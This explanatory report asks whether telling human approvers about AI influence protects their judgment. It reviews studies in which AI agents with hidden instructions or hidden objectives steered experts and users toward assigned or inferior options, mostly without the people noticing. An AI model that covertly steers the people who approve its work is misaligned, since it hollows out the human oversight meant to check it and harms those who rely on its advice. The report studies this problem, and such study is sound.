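# Does telling human approvers that an AI shaped their view protect their judgment?

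## Approval, influence and disclosure: the terms of the question

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) often require human approval as a safeguard. An AI system analyses a case and proposes an action, which takes effect only if a person, the approver, consents. Many organisations also use disclosure, telling the approver something about where the advice came from or what may have slanted it, in the hope that people who know about an influence can allow for it. Psychologists were studying whether people do so with human advisers well before AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) began to write recommendations.

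A manager at a city agency might have to decide whether to continue a job-training programme. An AI agent reviews the programme's records, recommends discontinuing it and writes a two-page summary. The manager reads the summary, finds nothing wrong with it and signs. Tony Bader, a technology executive, describes similar arrangements in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), including a recruiter with an AI-generated shortlist and a credit officer with a risk score. Bader argues that the system has already ranked the options, filtered and summarised the evidence, and set the default by the time anyone clicks "approve". His article is an opinion piece and contains no measurements, but it identifies steps before approval where an AI could influence the approver's judgment.

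### Where the AI shapes the manager's view

Influence starts with the selection of evidence. Suppose the agent read four hundred documents and its summary mentions nine. The manager can check those nine, but if the agent left out the interviews in which trainees praised the evening classes, the manager can't tell from the summary that they are missing.

The same result can be framed as "four in ten trainees found work" or "six in ten were still unemployed". *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites the classic medical example, in which patients are much more likely to consent to a treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared AI summaries of media interviews and product reviews with the originals, and found that the framing had changed in roughly 15% of cases for most models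 and 34.5% for one small model. Those models are now old, and reframing is not always harmful. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), the summaries of 86.6% of clickbait or sensational articles contained no clickbait or sensationalism, which probably benefits news readers. But the manager may not benefit when an AI puts an angry letter from trainees into calm prose, because this removes something that could bear on the decision.

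The agent then recommends an option, which can change how much evidence the approver demands before saying yes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) analyses this effect with signal detection theory, which separates how much evidence people demand from how well they tell two kinds of case apart. A manager who would have wanted two bad years before closing a programme might settle for one. Overall accuracy may not reveal the change, because the manager may wrongly close more sound programmes but also rightly close more failing ones.

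A recommendation also makes it harder to stay undecided. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people suspended judgment 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. When money was at stake, the rate with AI advice rose only to 7%. "I don't know" is a useful answer from an approver because it sends the file back.

Last, the agent or its designers may set the default, the option that takes effect unless the person chooses otherwise. The form might arrive with "discontinue" already ticked, or the programme might lapse on Friday unless the manager objects. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) attributes the power of defaults to a preference for whatever is already in place and a wish to avoid the effort of weighing alternatives. When US employers began to enrol new hires in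 retirement plans automatically, without changing the options available, participation rose from 49% to 86%, another result that *Mecha-nudges for Machines* cites.

### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring, one of two psychological tendencies that make these points of influence matter more, draws people's judgments toward a number or answer they saw first. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, but the prices swayed their valuations as much as those of undergraduates. The agents largely denied being influenced, while the students admitted it.

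AI summaries can set an anchor too. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate products three times: after the basic description, after either an AI summary or customers' own reviews, and after the other. Whichever of the two came first anchored the rating. Customer reviews could still displace an anchor set by the AI summary, but the summary could not displace one set by the reviews. The manager who signs after two pages never opens the original records, so they cannot displace the summary's anchor.

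Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The Transmitter gives a possible example from medicine: among 50 professional mammogram readers, the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. Automation bias differs from anchoring, which can affect even a manager who does all the work but starts from the agent's answer. The distinction matters for design because changing the order of the documents might reduce anchoring but not help a person who has stopped reading. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) say people reach that state because agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also note that the European Union's AI Act calls for overseers to remain alert to automation bias.

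### What a disclosure can contain

"We told the manager about the AI" could describe any of the notices below. The wording is invented for the training programme.

| Content of the disclosure | A notice to the manager | What the manager could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI was involved (a source label) | "An AI agent prepared this summary." | Apply a general view of AI work |
| The adviser has an interest (a conflict of interest) | "The agent's vendor sells the service that would replace this programme." | Suspect a slant and guess its direction |
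| Which way the AI leans (a bias warning that gives a direction) | "This agent tends to favour discontinuing programmes." | Correct in a known direction by a guessed amount |
| How often it errs | "One in five of its past recommendations proved wrong." | Decide how much checking is worthwhile, without knowing whether this case is the bad one |
| How it reasoned | "The agent gave costs more importance than job placements, and used these records." | Check the argument in this particular case |

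A bias warning can also omit the direction of the bias ("this advice may be slanted"), which gives the manager a reason to be suspicious but little information to correct for it.

The content of a disclosure makes a measurable difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without any disclosure, attitudes moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. With a prominent source label, they moved 13.1 points, practically the same. A third group moved 6.3 points after seeing both the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue, its method and the order to conceal its aim. Of those who saw only the label, 97.8% recalled it, but it told them almost nothing new because 98–99% of people in every group already knew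 they were talking to an AI.

That experiment concerned political attitudes, and the fuller notice combined several disclosures, so the results cannot show which of them produced the effect. They do show that disclosure should not be treated as one thing. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, similarly distinguishes between disclosing AI authorship, disclosing personalisation and warning of a bias in a particular direction.

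An explanation of an AI's reasoning is also different from the evidence behind it. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, people with access to the underlying evidence could evaluate the AI's output whichever type of explanation came with it. They could open the evidence with one click from the task screen. A manager who has a persuasive account of the agent's reasoning but cannot easily check the placement records is less able to evaluate the agent's output.

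### The claim that a warned person will discount

The case for disclosure assumes that the approver notices the warning, infers that the advice may be slanted, estimates the direction and size of the slant, and corrects for it. It also assumes that the adviser gives the same advice whether or not anyone discloses the slant. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr base their version on persuasion knowledge, the idea that people resist more when they recognise an attempt to persuade them. All of this is plausible but needs to be tested, and any step could fail.

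Testing it requires a measure of how far advice moves someone. Researchers commonly use the judge-adviser set-up: a person makes an estimate, sees the advice and then gives a final estimate. The weight on advice is the share of the distance that the person travels:

w = (final − own) / (advice − own)

Suppose the manager expects 40% of this year's trainees to be out of work a year later. The agent estimates 60% in its summary, and the manager revises the forecast to 50%. Then w = (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. A manager who ignored the agent would have w = 0, and one who adopted its figure would have w = 1.

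People usually move less than halfway towards an adviser's opinion. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved 37% of the way towards the advice when the experimenters described the adviser neutrally, 48% when the description suggested high quality and 32% when it suggested low quality. The low-quality description therefore reduced the movement by only five percentage points compared with the neutral one. This gives little reason to expect that a warning about bias would make people give advice much less weight, though it doesn't settle the question, because a low-quality adviser is not the same as a biased one.

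The term "discounting" is also ambiguous. Suppose the agent's honest figure would have been 50 and a slant added 10. With w = 0.5, half of the slant reaches the manager's answer, which is 50 instead of the 45 that honest advice would have produced. A warned manager could get back to 45 either by subtracting 10 from the advice and weighing it as before, or by leaving the advice at 60 and halving the weight to 0.25.

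The agreement is a coincidence of the manager's starting estimate. A manager who started at 55 should come down to 52.5 after hearing an honest 50, but halving the weight on the slanted 60 moves that manager up to 56.25. No weight between 0 and 1 can produce 52.5, because 60 is above the manager's estimate and 52.5 is below it. To correct properly, the manager must know the slant's direction and approximate size, neither of which a source label provides. General distrust also discards good information if the 60 was honest after all.

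The formula is undefined when the person's own estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero, and small gaps between the two produce erratic values. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the researchers dropped gaps below five units and cut off values outside the range from 0 to 1. The resulting weight on advice was 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. A different statistical estimate from the same rounds gave 0.55 for both. Results from different studies can therefore be compared safely only if they were calculated the same way. An average can also mislead, since a mean of 0.5 might come from ten people who each moved halfway to the advice or from five who ignored it and five who adopted it fully.

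For yes-or-no decisions, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the "switch fraction", which is how often people change their first answer to match the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that cases where the first answer already matched the AI's cannot reveal reliance. The switch fraction also cannot be calculated for the manager who signs after reading the summary, because no first answer was recorded.

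### What would count as protection

A high weight on advice does not prove harm. The manager's move from 40 to 50 has a weight of 0.5 however many of the trainees turn out to be unemployed. If the figure is 48%, the move cut the error from 8 points to 2, but if it is 38%, the move raised the error from 2 points to 12.

Where decisions can be checked against the truth, disclosure protects judgment if it brings final decisions closer to the truth than they would have been without it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of a related idea, appropriate reliance, which it describes as telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. People can fail at this by accepting wrong advice, which is over-reliance, or by rejecting correct advice, which is under-reliance.

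Lower trust is a different outcome from lower reliance. Trust is an attitude, which researchers often measure by questionnaire, while reliance is what people do, and one can be high while the other is low. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, participants who considered the AI's advice less correct moved further towards it. Wang and colleagues found that shoppers consistently rated customer reviews as more helpful than AI summaries, even where the summaries had influenced them more. If an agency adds a notice and then finds in a survey that its managers have grown more sceptical of the agent, it has learned very little about their decisions.

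More frequent rejection can mislead in the same way if it is taken as a sign of independent judgment. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in only 9.7%, so overriding was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to remove one. Together with the study's other results, these figures imply that the AI was right in about three-quarters of trials, while people's final decisions were right in about 64%. Someone who accepted all the advice would have done better, which is a reason not to judge reviewers by how often they override. It is a poor reason to accept everything, because that person would have caught none of the AI's mistakes.

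Many approvals have no right answer to compare with, even in hindsight. The evidence on the training programme might support either keeping it or closing it, depending on how one weighs its cost against a modest gain in employment. An AI can still have a lean, meaning that it favours one of several defensible options. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, measured the lean's influence on professional analysts by assigning it at random. A random lean carries no information about which option is better, and a systematic difference between groups assigned different leans shows its influence.

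Suppose 100 managers review a file with an agent that leans towards closing the programme, and another 100 review the same file with an agent that leans towards keeping it. If 70 in the first group close it and 40 in the second do, dependence on the lean is 30 percentage points. If the trial is repeated with a disclosure and the gap falls to 10 points, the disclosure has protected the managers' judgment in this sense. If the gap stays at 30, it has not, even if the managers say they have become more suspicious.

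A negative gap also shows influence. If managers always did the opposite of what the agent favoured, the gap would be minus 100 points, and the agent would determine their decisions as completely as if they obeyed it. A gap of zero does not show that managers are weighing the evidence, because they could produce the same result by tossing a coin. A sound trial therefore also varies the evidence, for instance by giving some managers a file with much better placement results, and checks that their decisions change in response.

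## How far an AI's recommendation moves the approver

When an analyst and an AI agent choose the same method, their agreement doesn't show whether the agent persuaded the analyst or the analyst would have chosen it anyway. To separate the two, Herdağdelen and colleagues used a coin flip in their October 2026 trial to decide what the agent would favour. They wanted to test what Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes as the usual assumption, that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers but the expert still makes the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen's colleagues Joren and Tamkin work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Herdağdelen belonged to its fellows programme.

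### A trial with randomly assigned leans

The 50 participants all practised causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of an action. Each played the lead analyst for an invented farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advisory service for its member farms. The analyst had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend rolling it out to every farm or discontinuing it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of roughly 3–4% to justify the service, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial. Participants spent about an hour on the task with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to a German account, KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

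Farms that sign up for advice may already be better run than farms that don't, so a raw comparison of the two would mislead. An analyst has to make several choices before reaching any estimate, and competent analysts could disagree on each. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options:

| Decision | The two defensible options | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per operating cost | Whether a farm that harvests more by spending more has improved |
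| Comparison method | Levels adjustment, or difference-in-differences | Comparing how productive the two groups of farms are, after correcting for known differences, or comparing how much each group changed |
| Farms covered | The full membership, or enrolled farms only | The effect if everyone took part, or the effect on those who chose to |
| Weighting | By production, or per farm | Whether large farms count for more |
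| Recommendation | Roll out, or discontinue | The fate of the service |

For each participant, a separate coin flip on each of the five decisions decided which side the agent favored, and the researchers put the result in the agent's hidden instructions. The agent had to argue honestly for that side, not alter the data, and switch sides if the data clearly supported the other one. Nobody told the participants any of this.

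The coin flips did not depend on the participants' training or tastes, so groups assigned opposite leans differed only by chance. As with the 200 managers reviewing the training programme, a gap between the groups' choices that is larger than chance would produce shows the agent's influence. Each decision had its own flip, so the researchers could also estimate the effect of one lean separately from the others.

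On the four analytical decisions, participants went with the agent's lean 86% of the time, when chance would have produced 50%. Measured as a gap between groups with opposite leans, the effect was 72 percentage points (p < 0.001). These are the same result on two scales. With two options and a fair coin,

agreement = 50% + (effect ÷ 2) = 50% + 36% = 86%.

In the simplest picture, 72 in every 100 decisions would have followed the coin whichever way it landed. The other 28 would have been the same regardless of the coin, and half of those matched the agent's recommendation by luck. If some participants chose an option because the agent opposed it, more than 72 in every 100 decisions must have followed the coin to offset those choices.

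The agent did not need to deceive anyone to get this result. KIberblick reports that the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and that participants often didn't ask. On 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. On 77% of decisions, the agent stated its position before the participant had taken one, and the researchers suspect that many participants had no view yet. Much of the effect may therefore have come from giving participants a first opinion, which is easier than changing one they already hold.

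But the agent could also change people's minds. When participants had already taken a side and the agent argued against it, they switched 60% of the time. That was 53 points more often than when the agent agreed with them (p < 0.001), which implies that about 7% switched when it agreed. Participants seldom spoke first, so these figures probably rest on far fewer decisions than the 86% does. Even so, they suggest that indifference doesn't explain the whole effect.

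### From technical choices to the recommendation

Deferring to an agent can do harm even when both options are defensible, because the choice can have further consequences. An analyst with no strong preference between two sound methods does save time by taking the one the agent offers.

When the agent leaned towards one recommendation, participants were 17 points more likely to give it as their final recommendation (p = 0.069). If the lean had no effect, a difference at least that large would turn up in about 7% of such trials, so the result misses the conventional 5% threshold. On a normal approximation, the figures are compatible with anything from no effect to about 35 points. With the lean, participants were also 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but with p = 0.110 this difference could easily be due to chance.

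However, participants had already made the four choices that produced their estimate before they reached the recommendation. Suppose, using invented figures, that the gain is 5% when measured per hectare and 2% when measured per operating cost. An analyst who accepted the first measure would find that the gain passed the board's threshold and recommend a rollout, while one who accepted the second would recommend discontinuing the service. Both would be reasoning correctly from their own numbers, and the agent would not have had to argue for either recommendation.

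Something like this seems to have happened. Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from the four randomly assigned analytical leans alone, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. They describe this analysis as exploratory, and with only 50 people the exact figure could change a good deal in a repeat. The mechanism is plausible, though, and it matters to an approver. The manager deciding about the job-training programme might strongly challenge the agent's advice to close it, but have already accepted without thinking that "success" means a job within three months.

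Turner similarly concludes that in data analysis generally, the code and calculations can all be correct while the result depends on choices the author barely considered. A reviewer who looks only for mistakes will miss these choices.

### How much the trial can establish

The researchers publicly registered the trial's analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing which one gives a good result. The 72-point effect is too large for late registration to explain, but the late registration is a reason to be more cautious about the borderline result on the final recommendation.

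The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and just under a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. Someone who had worked with farms for twenty years might hold firmer views about how to measure their productivity. 凤凰网 reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, but the trial had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate benefit of experience.

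The study also used only one task, with synthetic data, and the researchers had told the agent to take sides. An ordinary agent may argue less insistently, so the 72-point figure may not apply to every AI assistant. But ordinary agents aren't neutral either. Without an assigned lean, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If an organisation checks a decision by giving the same file to two teams that use the same model, the teams may agree because the model pushed both the same way, and their agreement would look like confirmation. According to 凤凰网, the researchers warn about this kind of false consensus, including in reviews of AI safety.

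The trial's most important limit for the question of disclosure is that no group knew about the lean. The trial shows how far an undisclosed lean can move trained people who are working directly with the data, but not how much, if at all, a notice would have reduced the 72 points. It also didn't test approvers who see only a finished summary, who have fewer chances than the analysts had to be persuaded along the way or to object.

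### The agent also improved the work

An organisation that removed the agent to end its influence would also lose some quality and speed. 凤凰网 reports that 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, against 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. The researchers did not assign people at random to work with or without the agent, so the two groups may have differed in skill or effort, and the true benefit could be smaller or larger than these figures suggest. Even so, an organisation would need a good reason to ignore a difference of 49 percentage points.

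Other evidence is less favourable. Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, describes 20 professionals who thought aloud while doing a data-science test that a major US company uses in hiring, all with access to the same AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The more expert participants tended to accept finishing less, and spent the time breaking the task into parts and checking the agent's output.

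The two findings can both be true. The Anthropic comparison is between work with an agent and work without one, while Iqbal compares heavier and lighter use of the same agent. People in Iqbal's study also chose how much to delegate, and those who felt least capable may have delegated most. Together, the studies suggest that expertise can help people catch bad work, but there is less reason to expect it to help when an AI leans toward one of two sound options, since neither contains bad work to catch.

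Approvers come to trust an agent that is rarely wrong about things they can check. They may then extend that trust to the agent's preferences, which nobody can check in the same way.

### When the AI favours a worse option

Both options in the Anthropic trial were defensible, so it didn't test whether people would also follow an AI towards something bad for them. *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes an experiment that did, which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026. They gave 233 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. Participants rated the options, consulted an AI adviser and rated them again.

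One adviser was neutral, another had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option, and a third had the same objective plus a set of established influence tactics. The two misaligned advisers multiplied the odds of preferring the inferior option by about five to eight. This effect is large even when converted from odds to percentages. If 20% of people would otherwise prefer a bad option, multiplying the odds by five raises that to 56%. In the experiment, preferences shifted by up to 38 percentage points on financial decisions and up to 20 on emotional ones.

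The participants made personal choices in a short exercise, without the duties of a professional approver. The advisers were also built to mislead, unlike the agent in the Anthropic trial. Still, the experiment rules out one comforting interpretation of that trial, that people follow an AI only when doing so does them no harm.

### Why approvers cannot report the influence themselves

Participants in the Anthropic trial recalled most of their decisions accurately. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half (52%) rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Nobody suspected that the researchers had assigned the agent's positions. KIberblick reports that participants who followed the agent's lean every time were as confident in their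 recommendation as everyone else.

That doesn't mean the other 85% were hiding something or had noticed nothing. People who are asked why they measured yield per hectare will naturally explain why it is a good measure, and people convinced by a good argument will repeat it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or merely went along. Either way, someone who reads the justification later sees a sensible argument under an expert's name, with no sign that an agent supplied it or that a different coin flip would probably have produced an equally sensible argument for the opposite choice.

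If an analyst prepares a recommendation with an agent and a manager approves it, the manager may depend on the analyst to disclose the agent's part. Most of these analysts did not mention it, though they had no apparent reason to conceal it.

People have trouble detecting an agent's influence on them partly because it is the difference between what they chose and what they would have chosen if the agent had leaned the other way, and they experience only one of the two. By introspecting carefully, they can recover their reasons, but they can't learn whether they would have found other reasons just as convincing. The researchers couldn't have determined the influence on a single participant either, and could measure it only by comparing groups.

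Professional experience may make people's explanations of their decisions more persuasive but no more accurate. The Transmitter reports that estate agents whose valuations followed manipulated listing prices insisted they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment, which are the same reasons an uninfluenced agent would give.

Asking people whether the AI helped them is not much better. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants called the two misaligned advisers helpful on financial decisions, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. A large survey might detect a problem from that difference. On emotional decisions, however, one of the misaligned advisers scored 86.5%, nearly the same as the neutral adviser's 87.2%. An individual user's satisfaction was almost no evidence that the advice had served them.

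An approval form that asks "Did the AI influence your decision?" therefore records what approvers believe about their own thinking. If the manager of the training programme answers "no", that isn't evidence of independence, and a "yes" doesn't show how much influence the AI had. A policy that requires approvers to declare AI influence only when they think it was significant has the same weakness, since the people the agent has moved furthest may not think they have anything to declare. So does treating a signature as proof of independent judgment. Better evidence has to come from what approvers do, such as a verdict they recorded before seeing the agent's, or a comparison of the decisions they make when the agent leans towards approval and when it leans against.

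## What disclosing a conflict of interest does to the adviser

People who argue for disclosure assume, among other things, that it won't change the advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this assumption with human advisers who helped people estimate the value of jars of coins. Advisers with a disclosed conflict of interest gave more biased advice than advisers with a hidden one, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to offset the added bias.

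### The coin-jar experiment

The participants were 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University, each of whom was either an adviser or an estimator throughout. Cain's doctoral dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the details. In each of six rounds, the advisers examined a jar of coins closely and wrote down a suggested value. Each estimator received one adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and wrote down an estimate. Only the advisers knew that every jar held between $10 and $30.

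Estimators earned $5 if they came within 50 cents of the true value, less as the error grew, and nothing if they were more than $5 off. In the first condition, advisers were paid on the same schedule, so both wanted an accurate estimate, and a note told the estimator this. In the second, advisers earned more the further the estimate rose above the true value, from $1 for an overestimate of 50 cents up to $5.50 for one of more than $5. The estimators did not know this. The third condition used the same payments as the second, but a note in large bold type under the advice told the estimator that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimate was.

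After giving their advice, the advisers wrote down their private estimates of the jar's value, and could earn up to $2 for accuracy. The difference between the advice and the private estimate shows how far they knowingly exaggerated.

| Average per jar (true value $18.16) | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
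| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Advice minus estimate | $2.27 | $3.35 | $6.02 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure did make the estimators more cautious. They went $6.02 below the advice on average, compared with $3.35 when the conflict was hidden. But the advice had risen by more than that:

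$4.00 more advice = $2.67 more discounting + $1.33 higher estimates.

To end up where they would have been without the disclosure, the estimators needed to discount by $7.35.

The rise in advice is statistically significant (p < 0.05), but the rise in estimates (p = 0.19) could easily be chance. The fall in estimators' earnings (p = 0.052) and the rise in advisers' earnings (p = 0.07) narrowly miss significance.

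Individual estimates were less accurate under disclosure, missing by $6.69 on average, against $5.14 with a hidden conflict (p < 0.01). The average estimate under disclosure was $18.14, almost exactly the true average of $18.16. But estimates that are far too high and far too low can average out to the right number, and estimators earned nothing for an accurate average. Students also tended to undervalue the coins, so exaggerated advice was sometimes more accurate than an honest guess would have been. Cain acknowledges that an estimator who sensibly discounted conflicted advice could therefore end up further from the right answer.

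### A repeat with house prices

Cain and his co-authors therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people, who estimated what four houses in Pittsburgh had sold for. Everyone saw a photograph, a map and basic facts about each house, and advisers also saw its tax valuation and the prices of similar homes nearby. People knew much more about these houses than about the jars, and each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds. Advisers with a disclosed conflict had to copy out the disclosure by hand.

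The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,138 when the conflict was hidden and $255,394 when it was disclosed. This time the estimators clearly discounted the advice more after a disclosure, by $25,609 instead of $11,216 (p < 0.05), which moved their estimates in the right direction, but still not far enough. Their estimates were about $8,000 higher with disclosure than without, though that difference could be chance, and their earnings fell from $1.37 to $0.87 per house (p < 0.05).

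In a fourth condition, advisers disclosed that they had no conflict. Their advice averaged $204,640, almost the same as the $204,331 average from unconflicted advisers who disclosed nothing. Disclosure therefore inflated advice only when the adviser had a conflict.

In both experiments, estimators learned the true values in the later rounds, but this didn't noticeably help them. There were few such rounds, though, and Cain thinks people with long experience of conflicted advisers, such as institutional investors, might learn how much to discount the advice.

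### Moral licensing and strategic exaggeration

Cain and his co-authors proposed two explanations. The first is moral licensing, in which people feel freer to act in their own interest after doing something honest. Most advisers with a hidden conflict hold back somewhat because they don't want to mislead someone who trusts them. Once they have warned that person, they may feel that exaggerating is fair.

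The second is strategic exaggeration, in which the adviser overstates the advice because the recipient will probably discount it. Suppose an adviser wants a final estimate of 20. If the recipient takes advice at face value, the adviser says 20. If the adviser expects the recipient to take off 4 after reading a disclosure, then

advice = desired estimate + expected discount = 20 + 4 = 24.

A recipient who subtracts the expected 4 ends up at 20, so the disclosure has made no difference. One who subtracts only 2 ends up at 22 and would have been better off without the warning. Only a recipient who subtracts more than the adviser expected benefits from the disclosure.

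The adviser has to exaggerate much more if recipients discount by giving the advice less weight. Suppose the recipient's own estimate is 16 and the adviser wants the final estimate to be 20. If the recipient gives the advice a weight of 0.5, the adviser must say 24, because 16 + 0.5 × (24 − 16) = 20. If the weight is 0.25, the adviser must say 32. The recipient will stop believing the number if it is too high, which gives the adviser a reason to limit the exaggeration.

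Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, point out a puzzle in this explanation. An entirely selfish adviser who gains from higher estimates should already exaggerate as much as possible without disclosure. Disclosure can make a difference only if advisers would otherwise exaggerate less than they could. They might hold back out of conscience. In the coin-jar experiment, they also had a financial reason to hold back, because the payments stopped rising once the estimate was more than $5 too high.

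*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) studied the two mechanisms in separate experiments. The experiment on strategic exaggeration had mixed results. Many of the advisers who changed their advice after a disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group made it less biased because they expected recipients who knew about the conflict to dismiss an obvious exaggeration. The results on moral licensing were more consistent. Participants judged deliberately misleading advice to be less unethical if the conflict was disclosed first.

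However, that second experiment measured what people thought acceptable, and the advice they would have given might not have changed to match. Neither experiment shows how much of the extra $4.00 in the coin-jar advice came from each mechanism. The split may not matter much to an organisation with human advisers, since both mechanisms make the advice worse. It matters more when the adviser is an AI, which might be affected by only one of them.

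### When disclosure improved the advice

The advisers in these experiments could not get rid of their conflicts. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to get rid of theirs. Advisees estimated how many dots in a grid of 900 were filled in, and earned $5 if they came within 10 of the true number. They saw only nine of the dots, while their advisers knew the exact number filled.

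In the first experiment, the conflict was unavoidable and disclosure backfired again. Advisers overstated the number of dots by 29 on average when the conflict was hidden and by 92 when it was disclosed. Recipients told about the conflict trusted the advice less, but their estimates were 100 dots too high, compared with 14 for those who weren't told.

In the second experiment, advisers could turn down the conflicted payment and instead earn $5 if the recipient's estimate was accurate. When they would not have to disclose their choice, 63% took the conflicted payment, compared with 33% when they would. With disclosure, the average overstatement fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of recipients with an accurate estimate rose from 14% to 35%. In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, 39% accepted the conflict without disclosure and 16% with it. When disclosure was voluntary,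 24% accepted the conflict, and every adviser who turned it down chose to tell the recipient.

Disclosure worked in these experiments by reducing the number of conflicted advisers, but it did little about those who remained. In the third experiment, advisers who accepted the conflict overstated the number of dots by 144 without disclosure and by 146 with mandatory disclosure, and the estimates of the people they advised were about 90 dots too high in both cases. Only 14 advisers accepted a conflict that they had to disclose, so these averages are rough, but they show no sign that recipients protected themselves once they knew. They also show no sign of moral licensing, which Sah and Loewenstein suggest may be harder to feel when people have chosen the conflict themselves.

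When advisers can't avoid a conflict of interest, concern for their reputation might keep their advice unbiased, but perhaps not once the conflict is disclosed. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2020), advisers competed for customers, who could see the star ratings that earlier customers had given. An adviser earned 75 cents from each customer who chose them, and another 50 cents if the customer then picked jar A over jar B. Without disclosure, the advisers showed no bias. They valued the same jars 11 cents lower when they stood to earn the bonus on them, a difference well within chance. With disclosure, they valued the jars 52 cents higher when they stood to earn the bonus.

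The advisers therefore seem to have stayed honest out of concern for their ratings until disclosure gave them an excuse not to. But the effect is small, at 52 cents for jars worth about $18, and the study had only 36 advisers. The difference is significant in a simple test (p = 0.01) but only marginally so (p = 0.099) in an analysis that accounts for each adviser making many estimates. Deck and Tracy interpret it as moral licensing, though an adviser who expected customers to mark down jar A would have had a strategic reason to do the same thing.

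### Which results apply outside the laboratory

Other experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias when recipients can punish advisers or see their past results. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these results depend on conditions that professionals rarely face. In one experiment, advisers knew the true value to within a very narrow range, so recipients who later saw that value could tell if an adviser had lied. In another, an adviser who gave bad advice was certain to be penalised if the recipient requested a penalty. A doctor who prescribes a sponsor's drug usually has a plausible medical reason, and may sincerely believe in it. Patients can't easily tell whether a bad outcome came from biased advice or bad luck.

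Cain is defending his own earlier findings here, but his argument is reasonable and fits the dot experiments. The advisers in those experiments knew the exact answer. When the conflict was disclosed, 67% of them still recommended a number too high for the recipient to earn anything, compared with 33% when it was hidden. The recipients had no chance to catch them. Advisers seem to need the prospect of consequences to keep them from lying, and knowing the truth doesn't create any.

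Cain and Banker say that bias in the real world is often unintentional, but the extra bias in the coin-jar experiment seems to have been mostly deliberate. Disclosure barely changed conflicted advisers' private estimates ($16.79 and $16.95), while the amount they added to those estimates rose from $3.32 to $7.10. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that disclosure would worsen the advice of a doctor who sincerely believes in the sponsor's drug, and no reason to think it would improve that advice.

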